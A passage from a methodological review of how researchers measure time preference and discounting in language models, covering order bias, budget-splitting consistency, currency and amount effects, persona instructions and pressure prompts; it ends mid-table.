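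Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 seems patient, with a stable preference, when the prompt gives no deadline, but with a two-year deadline it almost always chose the option listed first. Each deadline has 48 pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the options. At two years the model's choice flipped in all 48 pairs, so 50% of its choices were for the late sum. The percentages for one year imply that its choice flipped in 45 pairs and that it chose the early sum in both orders in the other three. At five years its choice also flipped in 45 pairs, but in the other three it chose the late sum both times. Changing the labels from a/b to x/y made almost no difference, so the bias seems to follow an option's position in the list rather than the letter "a".

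With a five-year deadline, the older Qwen3-4B usually chose the sum that arrives five years after the deadline, whichever order the options were in. Its coherence over the three deadlines was 24%. Swapping the order can't detect this kind of mistake because the choice doesn't depend on the options' position.

The models that reached 95–100% coherence were the Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. Rios-Sialer and colleagues discount the Claude results because these models almost never took the late sum at any deadline under ten years and nearly always took it at ten. They read this as a crude cutoff rule rather than reasoning about which payment arrives in time. The pattern is weak evidence for such a rule, because the late payment always came after exactly ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten. Moving the payment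 to seven years, for example, would separate the two explanations.

The results without a deadline give a stronger reason for caution, because option order strongly affected some of these models' choices. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the late sum 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100% and 23%. Their averages, 55% and 62%, mostly reflect a habit of picking the second option, though they look like a mild preference for waiting. Haiku may still have a weak preference for waiting, since it chose the late sum in every pair where it chose the same sum in both orders. Sonnet was fully coherent with a deadline and swayed by order without one, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 showed the opposite pattern. A test of order effects on one type of question is therefore weak evidence about the same model's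 behavior on another type.

### Switching points

Order effects take a different form when models answer with a row number, as on the price list that Mazyaki and colleagues used. Some models, including Grok-3 and Gemma, gave the same row number on every trial.

A model that keeps answering with the same row number could have a fixed preference or just a tendency to pick that number. Printing the rows in reverse would distinguish the two, because a fixed preference would then correspond to a different row number. Researchers already do this with rating scales. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave models each scale twice, once running from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all" and once in reverse.

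The direction of the numbering can also mislead. On this price list, a low number indicates patience because the model switches to the later option earlier in the list. GPT-4o's measured patience fell when the prompt told it to be future-oriented, which Mazyaki and colleagues attribute to a misunderstanding of the instruction. The model may instead have associated a more distant future with a higher number. Presenting each choice separately would prevent this confusion.

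### Splitting a budget

A third format lets the model divide money between two dates. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to split 100 points between a payment today and a payment in one month. The exchange rates changed across 25 rounds, so a point could be worth more today in one round and more next month in another. They repeated the 25 rounds 100 times, and used the same design for splitting points between risky assets, between oneself and a stranger, and between meat and tomatoes.

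The score measures how closely one set of preferences could explain all 25 splits, with 1 meaning no contradictions. Suppose a point buys one unit today or two next month, and the chooser takes 100 units today. In another round, a point buys two units today or one next month, and the chooser takes 100 units next month. In each round, the other round's choice would have cost only 50 points, so no one who consistently prefers more to less would make both choices. This pair scores 0.5 because the budgets have to shrink by half before the contradiction disappears.

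GPT-3.5 averaged 0.997 for consistency on the choices over time, and 89 of its 100 sets of choices had no contradictions. People in a parallel experiment averaged 0.985. The model almost always moved its points towards the cheaper date, which is surprising because the size of the later reward made no difference in the paired choices that Goli and Singh gave GPT-3.5.

Two format changes made the model's choices less consistent. The original prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues changed this to "Y points = 1 unit" and kept the same budgets, the score for choices over time fell to 0.884 and the model nearly stopped responding to price. When they had the model pick from 11 preset splits instead of choosing its own, the score fell to 0.908. People's scores also fell in both versions, but by less. Raising the temperature or assigning the model an age, sex, education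 level or ethnicity made no difference to the score.

With the 11 options, GPT-3.5 also put the whole budget on one date more often. If the list ran in order along the budget, these choices were the first and last options, so GPT-3.5 may have picked some of them because of their position. In a summary also titled *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Chen and Liu (2025) say the drops may be due to too little training on unusual formats.

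A high score shows that some set of preferences fits the answers, but not that those preferences concern time. Chen and colleagues' estimates of weight and curvature from the original format give reason to doubt that they do. The weight is how much the first item in each pair counts, and 0.5 means both items count equally. A curvature of 1 means the chooser puts everything on the cheaper item, and lower values mean a more even split.

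| Choice between | GPT-3.5 weight | Human weight | GPT-3.5 curvature | Human curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and worse outcome of a gamble | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Today and next month | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Self and stranger | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Taken at face value, a weight of 0.504 on today means that a payment keeps 0.496/0.504, or 98.4%, of its value over a month. That is a δ of about 0.2, compared with nearly 0.9 for the people in the experiment. But GPT-3.5 treated today and next month much as it treated meat and tomatoes. The rule "buy somewhat more of whatever is cheaper" would produce all four rows, and it would make the model appear patient because it treats both options alike. People's numbers differ far more from row to row. Chen and colleagues made no estimates for the two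 altered formats because the answers were too inconsistent, so it is also unknown whether the low discount rate would hold in those formats.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, in which each option comes first half the time, as in the grid that Goli and Singh used. If the bias multiplies the odds by the same amount in both directions, counterbalancing gives the correct point of indifference, but the choices still look noisier than they are. For example, if a model would favour waiting by ten to one without any bias, and coming first multiplies an option's odds by ten, the model waits 99% of the time when the later option comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is about 75%, compared with 91% without the bias. Reporting the two orders separately, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues do, makes this visible without extra data.

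Randomizing the order of the options for each question is a looser control than showing every pair in both orders. Tak and colleagues showed each pair of payments twice in random order, but two independent draws give the same order half the time, so a design like this can leave many pairs unswapped. Shuffling the questions, as Ozer and Nti did with the 27 Kirby items, spreads out the influence of earlier questions on later ones but doesn't correct for a model's preference for one answer letter.

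Researchers can also discard any questionnaire on which the model gave the same letter throughout. When Ozer and Nti did this, one of the smaller effects they had found from a stressful prompt disappeared. The filter catches a model that always answers A, but misses one that favors a letter without always choosing it. It can also remove real answers. In their design, the immediate payment had the same letter throughout a questionnaire, so a model patient enough to wait on all 27 items would also give 27 identical letters. Varying the letter from item to item would avoid this.

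A researcher with access to token probabilities can also correct for order bias by calculation. In the example above, the odds of waiting were 100 to 1 in one order and 1 to 1 in the other, and the square root of their product gives the unbiased odds of 10 to 1. Ok and colleagues tested a related method that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then picks the option with the larger product. It removed about a third of the flips in their benchmarks, partly by choosing the same wrong option each time. Another method, which divides out the model's general bias toward each letter, made the flips less lopsided but removed almost none of them.

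With only two options, the product of an option's probabilities under the two orders is the same whichever order comes first, so the resulting choice can't flip. Even a model that always answers A would yield a firm choice, based on whatever tiny difference remained between its probabilities. Researchers can check such choices against the correct answers in a benchmark, but a choice between $40 now and $55 in two months has no correct answer.

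For models that return only text, *GYROval* concludes that swapping the options is the only workable remedy, since neither telling the model that the order is random nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. Buchanan and Foster estimate the probabilities these models don't return by asking the same question many times. This works best when the answers vary, because if a model gives the same answer in all 100 trials, its odds could be 100 to 1 or a million to 1, and the correction depends on which.

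## Currency, amounts and the wording of the choice

The order in which a prompt lists two payments does not affect their value, so any effect of order is an error. The effects of changing the currency or amount are harder to judge, because a person may have good reasons to treat dollars differently from tokens, or $20,000 differently from $20. If a model gives the same answer in every case, it could have a consistent preference, or its answers may not depend on the question.

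### Dollars, kroner and tokens

Goli and Singh made their offers in tokens so they could ask the same question in 22 languages. To check that the word "token" wasn't causing odd behaviour, they also ran the study in English with US dollars and in Danish with kroner. The table shows the value today of 1,000 units due in a year, calculated from each discount rate δ as 1,000/(1 + δ). The token ranges span the confidence intervals for the two groups of languages they pooled.

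| Respondent and unit | δ | Value today of 1,000 units due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, dollars, English | 1.188 | 457 |
| GPT-4, kroner, Danish | 1.287 | 437 |
| GPT-4, tokens, direct answers | 1.7 to 2.2 | 312 to 368 |
| GPT-4, tokens, reasoned answers | 1.2 to 1.5 | 405 to 453 |
| People, dollars | 0.04 to 0.3 | 769 to 962 |
| People, kroner | 0.25 to 0.28 | 781 to 799 |

The size of the currency effect depends on whether GPT-4 answered these questions directly or reasoned first, which Goli and Singh don't state. It more likely answered directly, because they report the two figures in a note to a sentence about direct answers. In that case, $1,000 due in a year was worth $457 now, at least a third more than the 312 to 339 for tokens in the group of languages that includes English. If GPT-4 reasoned first, the tokens were worth 405 to 435, so most of the difference disappears, and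 for kroner all of it does. Comparing one language with a group is rough in either case, because δ varied considerably between languages.

The two currencies may not differ from each other either, since the gap between their estimates is smaller than the standard error of the kroner estimate (0.114).

A currency name brings in facts that the prompt leaves out, such as inflation. Inflation should make a respondent look less patient in dollars than in a unit that holds its value. If prices rise 3% a year, someone with a δ of 2 for goods has a δ of 3 × 1.03 − 1 = 2.09 for dollars. GPT-4 looked more patient in dollars, if anything, which inflation would not explain.

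Interest rates are a better explanation for the difference between dollars and survey tokens. Someone who can save and borrow at 5% should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient they are, because they can use the bank to move their spending to the date they prefer. There is no market for saving or borrowing survey tokens. But a model that applied this reasoning fully would have a δ of about 0.05 for dollars, and GPT-4's stayed above 1.

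The amounts change too. A thousand kroner is about $150, and a thousand tokens have no fixed value. Familiarity may also matter, because training data contains many worked examples of compound interest in dollars, while a token may be an arcade coin, a casino chip or a unit of cryptocurrency. GPT-4's explanations give a hint of this. In the topic analysis by Goli and Singh, "chip" is among the 20 most typical words of the risk topic, although the English prompt mentions only tokens. The word used for "token" in some languages was probably translated back into English as "chip". If so, GPT-4 was choosing between amounts of something associated with gambling in those languages, which may have made it write more about risk.

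### When a different answer makes sense

Inflation and the risk of default are good reasons to prefer money now. Both can go into the exponential formula:

V = A × (1 − h)^t / [(1 + δ)(1 + π)]^t

Here π is the yearly inflation rate and h is the chance, each year, that the payer defaults. A researcher who sees only the choices measures all three together, as a single rate of

(1 + δ)(1 + π)/(1 − h) − 1

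With δ = 0.05, π = 0.03 and h = 0.1, the measured rate is 0.20, four times the true δ. GPT-4's measured rate of 1.188 for dollars would be consistent with someone who had the same δ and π but expected 51% of promised payments to fail within a year. That is far too high a failure rate to expect from a survey, but the prompt never guaranteed payment, and GPT-4's explanations often mentioned risk.

A model should choose the later payment less often when the prompt describes high inflation or an unreliable payer. It should not change its answer when $10 is written as 1,000 cents, because only the unit has changed. Replacing dollars with tokens falls between these cases, because the token has no stated value. A made-up currency with a stated exchange rate would allow a cleaner comparison.

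A reason can also be relevant but far too weak to justify the choice. In transcripts from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B cited inflation as a reason to take $31 today over $85 in a week. Inflation would have had to reach 174% in that week to justify this. The model also wrote that both payments were guaranteed.

### Larger amounts

Multiplying both payments by 100 changes neither their ratio nor their dates, so under the exponential and hyperbolic formulas the choice should stay the same. People break this rule, and someone who won't wait a month to turn $20 into $25 may well wait a month to turn $2,000 into $2,500. Part of this magnitude effect may be sensible. If someone would pay $5 to avoid the nuisance of keeping track of a late payment, that nuisance cancels the whole gain on the small sums but barely reduces the gain on the large ones. A model has no such nuisance to avoid, so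 a magnitude effect in its answers would more likely come from imitating people or from the way it handles numbers.

To test for the effect, a researcher has to scale both sums by the same factor. In the deadline test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied only the late sum. A larger late sum also increases the return on waiting, so this tests the more basic requirement that models should choose an offer more often when it improves.

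Reward size made little difference to most models. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B took the later sum 97% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000 and $500,000. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 took it 94%, 100% and 94% of the time at the same three amounts. Each percentage covers 32 prompts, so 94% and 100% differ by only two answers.

This is weak evidence that the Qwen models ignore amounts, because a model that almost always waits can't choose the late sum much more often when the offer improves. With deadlines of one to five years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 took the late sum about half the time, and the size of the sum still had almost no effect. But size shouldn't matter in those prompts, because a payment that arrives after the deadline is no use however large it is. A late sum of $30,000 with no deadline would be a better test.

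A game with no choice between dates gives a cleaner test of scaling. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Cooperation rates shifted substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, so the five-model average didn't describe any of them.

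The scale also changed the effect of an instruction. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more after the prompt called them selfish than after it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the reverse. These results don't apply directly to choices over time, but they make it unsafe to assume that a model will have the same k for $40 or $55 as for $4,000 or $5,500.

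The weight a model gives an amount may also depend on whether other amounts appear in the same prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They fitted the ratings with a power curve, with the rating proportional to amount^ρ. When nine models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. At ρ = 0.2, a sum ten times as large gets a rating only 1.6 times as high. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were almost proportional to the money.

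If a curve like this also governed choices over time, it would distort the discount rate. A chooser who compares S^ρ with L^ρ/(1 + δ)^t, where S and L are the two sums and t is the gap in years, has an apparent rate of

(1 + δ)^(1/ρ) − 1

for a researcher who assumes that value is proportional to money. With a true δ of 0.1, the apparent rate is 0.11 at ρ = 0.95 and 0.61 at ρ = 0.2. The distortion is the same at every scale, so it would not produce a magnitude effect. It should also stay small in an ordinary choice question, which shows both sums at once, but it could be large if a researcher asked a model to rate each payment separately. Even that is uncertain, because Marks and Vollberg found that the models' ratings did not reliably explain their gambling choices any better than the amounts of money did.

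### The choice surfaces in *Sparks of Rationality*

Tak and colleagues used everyday sums and varied the amounts and the delays. In one set of questions, the later payment was about $25, $55 or $85 and arrived after 7 to 180 days. They compared each of these amounts with 14 payments available today, such as $11 to $24 for the $25 payment. A second set combined seven pairs of amounts, from $6 or $7 up to $40 or $57, with six pairs of dates. In some of the date pairs, the sooner payment was also two or four weeks away.

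They then fitted a surface that gives the probability of waiting for each combination of delay and percentage premium. As the comparison of thinking modes showed, the surfaces for most of the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models lacked the expected shape, in which a longer delay needs a larger premium. Even Qwen3-8B, the clearest exception, discounted only weakly over short delays. These failures occurred even though the instruction told the models to choose by "weighing the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait".

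The design may have contributed to the odd shapes. In the first set, Tak and colleagues cycled through the seven delays as the sooner payment increased. Taken literally, this pairs $11 with 7 days, $12 with 14 days and so on up to $17 with 180 days, then $18 with 7 days again. In the $25 band, the premium would average 83% at 7 days but only 26% at 180 days. When short delays mostly come with large premiums, the effects of delay and premium are harder to separate in a fit. The second set avoids this by combining every pair of amounts with every pair of dates.

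These surfaces can't show a magnitude effect, since the fit includes the premium but not the amount. To test for one, a researcher could add a term such as b₃ × ln(later sum) to the log-odds of waiting. A positive b₃ would mean the model is more likely to wait for larger sums at the same premium and delay. The three bands would suit this test better than the second set, where the premium rises with the amount, from 17% on $6 to 43% on $40.

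### Moving both dates into the future

The surface also treats some questions as equivalent that a hyperbolic discounter would answer differently. One of the pairs of amounts is $20 and $25. The gap is 14 days and the premium is 25% whether the dates are today and two weeks from now or four and six weeks from now. For the earlier dates, the indifference rate is k ≈ 0.018. For the later dates it comes from

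20/(1 + 28k) = 25/(1 + 42k)

which gives k ≈ 0.036. Anyone with a k between these two values takes the $20 today, but waits for the $25 when both payments are at least four weeks away. This kind of reversal is the standard test for hyperbolic discounting.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave a version of the test to 20 models. Each of the 1,000 test cases was set in a business scenario and contained two questions. In the first, the model chose between a smaller immediate reward and a larger one after a short wait. In the second, both rewards were far in the future, but the same length of time apart. The model could reason freely before it marked its preference on a seven-point scale. The score is positive if the model leans towards the sooner reward in the first question and the later reward in the second, and random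 answers score about zero.

The average was 0.24, and no model had a negative score. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 scored highest, with 0.80, followed by Qwen2.5 72B with 0.42. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.00, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all bias tests, so its score is not good evidence of consistent discounting.

The direction matches the human pattern, but the size of the score is hard to interpret. In most of the tests, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so moving from 4 to 5 on the scale gives 0.2 and moving from 1 to 7 gives 0.86. An average of 0.24 could come from small shifts in nearly every case or from complete reversals in about a quarter of them, and only reversals are clear evidence of hyperbolic discounting.

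An exponential discounter with noisy answers can also produce a positive score. Suppose the probability of taking the sooner reward is σ((S − L)/μ), where S and L are the present values of the sooner and later rewards. With S = 100, L = 80 and μ = 10, the model takes the sooner reward 88% of the time. If moving the dates halves both present values, the difference falls from 20 to 10, and the model takes the sooner reward 73% of the time. It chooses less consistently, but its discount rate hasn't changed. (In Goli and Singh's noise model, only the ratio of the two values matters, so the percentage would stay the same.) The share of test cases in which a model crossed the midpoint of the scale would be more informative than the average score.

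### Eight wordings of one scenario

In the deadline test of 30 models, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also used eight wordings for the text around the payments. These varied the decision-maker's role (an individual, the head of a household or a committee) and the kind of explanation requested (reasoning, step-by-step reasoning or a brief justification). Some also stressed the trade-off or long-term thinking.

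Some models' share of late choices changed by more than 20 percentage points between wordings, while other models barely changed. A wording that made one family of models more likely to wait could make another less likely. The models differed most in their response to the wording that stressed long-term thinking and to one that presented the decision as a personal choice.

Not all of these shifts should count as instability. A prompt that stresses long-term thinking is close to an instruction, and a model that then picks the ten-year payment more often may be following it. A committee could also reasonably choose differently from a household that needs the money. But a request for a brief justification gives no reason to prefer either payment, and it is hard to see why stressing long-term thinking should make a model take the early sum more often.

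Chance could account for some of the spread. Without a deadline, each model answered only 12 prompts per wording, so three changed answers move the share by 25 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of eight shares also exaggerates the effect of wording. If a model answered every prompt by coin toss, the gap would average about 40 points even if wording had no effect. A model that nearly always waits would show a much smaller gap by chance.

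The prompts with deadlines are easier to interpret because they have a right answer. Most models chose correctly more often when the prompt described a committee or stressed the trade-off than with the plain wording or the personal-choice version. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, wording made no difference when the deadline matched one of the payment dates. When the deadline fell between those dates, some wordings pushed the model towards the early payment and others towards the late one, though the order of the options still mattered more. Wording can therefore change how well a model keeps track of the dates, which may account for part of a difference in measured patience between two prompts.

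## Personas and instructions about patience

Besides using prompts that hint at how to choose by stressing long-term thinking, researchers have given models direct instructions. In some, they assign the model a persona, such as a woman, a finance minister or a person living in Iran. In others, they specify an attitude ("be future-oriented") or a way of deciding ("be rational").

The evidence needed to judge whether a model has followed a persona or instruction depends on the prompt. A future-oriented respondent should wait more often, and the model's answers are enough to check this. Whether a person in Iran should wait more often than a person in the USA depends on how people in those countries choose. An instruction to be rational doesn't settle how patient to be, because a rational chooser can have a high or low discount rate as long as its choices are consistent.

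### Future-oriented and present-oriented instructions

Mazyaki and colleagues tried many such instructions with their eight-row price list. They tested two models each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Each row offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount due in one week, which fell by a cent per row from 20 cents in row 1 to 13 cents in row 8. One of 12 contexts preceded the list, and the model was to apply it to all its answers.

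| Type | Contexts |
|---|---|
| Identity | A human who has forgotten being an AI; an AI agent or assistant; a man; a woman |
| Place | A human living in Iran, in the USA or in Europe |
| Role | A finance minister |
| Attitude | Future-oriented; present-oriented |
| Circumstances | A national disaster, combined with the instruction to be human |
| Procedure | Think step by step without showing the steps |

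Mazyaki and colleagues measure a model's response to the two attitude instructions with a score they call manipulability:

manipulability = average discount factor when future-oriented − average discount factor when present-oriented

The score can be at most 0.33, because the list's discount factors range from 0.62 to 0.95. A model that averages 0.90 under the first instruction and 0.70 under the second scores 0.20.

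DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini scored near the maximum, and the other ten models scored well below it. Some of those ten, including GPT-4o, became less patient under the future-oriented instruction. GPT-4o's answers varied widely, and it answered only about 45 times per context. A model that picked rows at random that many times could easily score 0.04 above or below zero, so a small negative score doesn't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the instruction.

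The score also ignores how the model answers without any instruction. A model that is patient by default and drops to the bottom of the list when the prompt says "present-oriented" gets the full 0.33, even if "future-oriented" has no effect. Reporting the two shifts separately, each measured from the default, would show this difference. A high score also does not indicate human-like choice, since a model can reach the maximum only by jumping from one end of the list to the other.

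The patient end of the list is very coarse. A respondent who switches at row 2 prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week, so a reward keeps at least 95% of its value over the three weeks between the payments. The matching annual rate is

δ = (1/0.95)^(52/3) − 1 ≈ 1.4

Any δ between 0 and 1.4 therefore produces the same answer. That range includes the people in the studies that Goli and Singh cite, whose δ is 0.3 or less, and GPT-4, whose δ for dollars is 1.188. Under the hyperbolic formula, a switch at the far end of the list, in row 8, means a k between 0.024 and 0.031, close to the 0.025 of the heroin patients in Kirby's study. Kirby's controls, with a k of 0.013, would switch around row 5 or 6.

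The stakes are also small, since a respondent can gain at most seven cents by waiting. Many people would not bother to keep track of a payment that small, and a model that imitates them would look impatient here for a reason unrelated to how they treat their savings. The results don't show whether an instruction that shifts a model's answers by a few cents would also change its advice about a pension.

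### Finance ministers, men and women, and places

DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when given the role of a finance minister. None of the 12 models responded to location. Mazyaki and colleagues found the models generally poor at telling human identities apart, which they treat as a gap in the models' ability to personalize answers.

That conclusion needs human data, but the study reports no human answers, although it announces a comparison with human decision-makers. If people in Iran, Europe and the USA would all switch at the same row, a model that gives the same answer for all three is right. This could easily happen on such a coarse list, where people in a country with a typical δ of 0.1 and people in one with a typical δ of 1 would both switch at row 2. High inflation in Iran might be a reason to want money sooner, but only if the payment is in Iranian currency,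 and the prompt mentions only "cents".

The finance minister result has the same problem in reverse. The shift shows that the two models associate the office with patience, which seems to fit a job that involves planning for the long term. But a real minister who faces an election next year might be less patient than the average voter, and few people in any profession would decide about 19 cents the way they would decide fiscal policy.

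### The heroin-user persona

Human results on the same questionnaire exist for one persona, a heroin user whom Rios-Sialer and colleagues modelled on Kirby's patients. This persona is 36, has used heroin regularly for about eight years, has a high school education, and receives counselling and medication. The table compares k for this persona and the one with a stable job, based on the models' direct answers to the standard 27 choices.

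| Respondent | k, stable job or human controls | k, heroin users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 | 1.6 |
| People in Kirby's study | 0.013 | 0.025 | 1.9 |

Both models shifted in the right direction and by nearly the right ratio, but their levels of k were far off. Even when playing a heroin user, Qwen3-4B had a k about a third that of Kirby's controls, who used no drugs.

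The match in the ratios is also less impressive than it looks, because this questionnaire can only estimate k in steps. Three of the 27 items have an indifference rate of about 0.0025. The nearest items below have a rate of about 0.001, and the nearest above about 0.006. If a respondent's answers are all consistent, changing one or two of them is enough to move k from 0.0016 to 0.0025, or from 0.0025 to about 0.004. The models' consistency scores were between 85% and 93%, so two to four answers in each set didn't fit the estimated rate anyway. Each model completed the questionnaire only once per persona, so there is no variation between repeated runs to help judge whether a shift this small would persist under different wording.

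The search for flip points, which varied the later sum on each item, gives reason to doubt that it would. In Qwen3-4B, the heroin persona raised the mean k from 0.076 to 0.088. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the mean from 0.084 to 0.039, even without any written reasoning. The 8B means cover only the eight or nine items on which the search found a flip point. So the persona made Qwen3-8B slightly less patient on the original questions but apparently more patient in the search.

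When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the reversal also appeared on the original questions, with explanations about recovery. But when offered $69 today or $1,380 in 91 days, the model took the $69, and its explanation mentioned both buying drugs and avoiding relapse. The persona is both a long-term drug user and a patient in treatment, and the model's patience depended on which of these its explanation drew on.

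The two personas differ in more than heroin use. One has a stable job and average finances, while the other's work and finances are unspecified. Someone with no known income might want $40 today for reasons unrelated to heroin. To isolate the effect of heroin use, a researcher would have to give both personas the same job and finances, and add the treatment programme in a separate step.

### Instructions to be rational

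Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested whether telling models to be rational makes them less prone to human biases. They gave 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, 16 questions from the psychology literature. One question, about time, offered a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People usually take the $100 in the first choice but wait for the $110 in the second.

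Without any role instruction, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this reversal in all 100 trials, Llama 3 70B in 93 and GPT-4 in none. Under the hyperbolic formula, taking the $100 today implies a k above 0.1, about eight times that of Kirby's controls. By contrast, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a k of 0.0016 for both a Claude and a Gemini model on the Kirby questionnaire, though the versions may have been different. The question is a standard textbook illustration of hyperbolic discounting, so the models may have recognised it. Both choices also appeared in the same prompt, which made the contrast easy to see.

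Bini and colleagues then added a sentence before the questions telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Across the six questions about preferences, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points. A sentence about a "real-world retail investor" lowered it by 3.9 points. They report no separate figure for the time question. The rise on that question could have been about 26 points if it accounted for the whole effect, or zero if the five questions about risk did.

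Expected utility should have little effect on time preference, because it is a rule for weighing uncertain outcomes and doesn't include a discount rate. At most, it could make a reversal between the two choices less likely.

Bini and colleagues also suggest how the instruction works. Under the rational-investor sentence, models more often labelled their reasoning as analytical and gave high confidence ratings. When the researchers controlled for these labels and ratings, the effect of the instruction nearly vanished. However, the answer format put the choice before the confidence rating and the reasoning label, so the label could not have influenced the choice. It may describe an answer the model had already given.

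Ross and colleagues tried similar interventions in 2024 on GPT-4's attitudes to risk and loss, but not on its time discounting. Telling GPT-4 outright to seek or avoid risk had little reliable effect and sometimes backfired, while a single worked example did change its choices. Several of the other models handled the waiting task too poorly for an instruction to be patient to have been much use. Four of the six that failed the task's competence check sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum later.

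In one of their comparisons, GPT-4's choices between gambles shifted one way when it answered as a teenager or a senior citizen and another way when it advised one. This comparison would be worth repeating with delayed payments. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) draws a related distinction between role-play, in which the model takes on a character, and personalization, in which it adapts to a user. A financial assistant should take account of a user's impatience without necessarily sharing it. A model that plays an impatient teenager convincingly might still advise a teenager to save, so tests of role-play are weak evidence about the advice a model would give.

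### What a persona shift shows

When a persona instruction moves k in the expected direction, the model may have followed a cue in the prompt, applied a stereotype or drawn on knowledge of how such people choose. Following the cue is enough to explain the effect of "be present-oriented", because the instruction nearly gives the answer. The heroin persona doesn't mention patience, so a higher k has to come from something the model associates with heroin users. That could be a stereotype or knowledge of how they choose, and the direction of the shift doesn't show which, because both predict a higher k.

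Data on how members of a group choose, and on how outsiders expect them to choose, could show whether a model given a persona reproduces the group's behavior or its reputation. Kirby's patients had a k about twice that of the controls. If outsiders guessed that it was eight times as high, a model whose k doubled would match the patients' actual choices, while one whose k rose eightfold would match what outsiders expect. Comparing ratios also allows for a model whose k is too low overall, as it was in both Qwen models. Groups that outsiders wrongly expect to differ would make an especially good test, because the accurate response is no shift, which a measure like manipulability would treat as a failure to respond.

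Patience also varies within each group, and some heroin users are more patient than some controls. A model with real knowledge of the group should reproduce that overlap, while a model relying on a stereotype would probably make nearly all of the heroin users impatient. To check, a researcher could write several hundred profiles with different ages, incomes and histories, and compare the spread of the model's discount rates (k) with the spread among humans.

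A model may have learned from published results in its training data that heroin users discount about twice as steeply as non-users, which complicates the test. That knowledge wouldn't help with a group nobody has studied, so unpublished data from a new group would show whether the model can do more than repeat a known result.

### Answering as an AI or as a human

Mazyaki and colleagues told models in one instruction to answer entirely as an AI, and in another to forget that they are AIs and answer as a human. When told to answer as AIs, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini gave patient answers. The researchers conclude that models that understand time orientation come to regard themselves as future-oriented.

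A simpler explanation is that an AI has no use for 20 cents next week. A respondent with no time preference would take the larger sum whenever it arrived, which on this list means waiting from row 2 onwards. A very patient person would do the same, so the answers can't distinguish the two. Qwen's answers in the pilot by Ozer and Nti had the same ambiguity.

It would help to add a few rows in which the sooner option pays more than the later one, such as 21 cents against 20. A respondent with no time preference would take the 21 cents, and so would an ordinary patient person. A model that still chose the 20 cents would be treating "later" as the right answer for an AI, regardless of the amount. Row 1, where both options pay 20 cents, is a weaker test. A respondent with no time preference has no reason to prefer either option there, while anyone who discounts the future at all would take the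 sooner one.

The instruction to answer as a human is no more neutral, because the model has to supply an age, an income and a reason to want the money, and different choices could justify almost any row. Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoid some of this vagueness by specifying a 35-year-old with a steady job, but the job is itself a reason to be patient. Their comparison also lacks a condition with no persona, so we can't tell how much of the low k comes from the job. The job probably doesn't explain all of it, since the seven models that Ozer and Nti questioned without a persona had similarly low values.

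## Pressure, mood and earlier turns of a conversation

Those low values come from the plain condition of an experiment on pressure. Criminologists link low self-control to a preference for immediate rewards, and Ozer and Nti wanted to see whether pressure would bring out the same preference in a model. In September 2026 they tested seven models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), one from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol), one from Google (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and three from Chinese companies (Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

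### The pressure experiment

Each model answered the Kirby questionnaire 30 times per condition, with the items shuffled and the amounts multiplied by 1.3 in half of the runs. In the plain condition, the model saw only the questions. In the pressure condition, a fresh conversation also included a sentence that instructed the model to think it was under pressure and continued, "now I am asking your honest responses for the same questions". A strain scenario stated that the model had already failed several times, had been criticized each time and was frustrated, without using the word "pressure". In other conversations, the model answered the plain questions first and then received the pressure sentence in a second turn.

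The table shows the average change in k across the seven models, whose medians without pressure ran from 0.0003 to 0.006.

| Comparison | Change in k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sentence in a fresh conversation, against plain questions | 2.8-fold | 2.2 to 3.6 |
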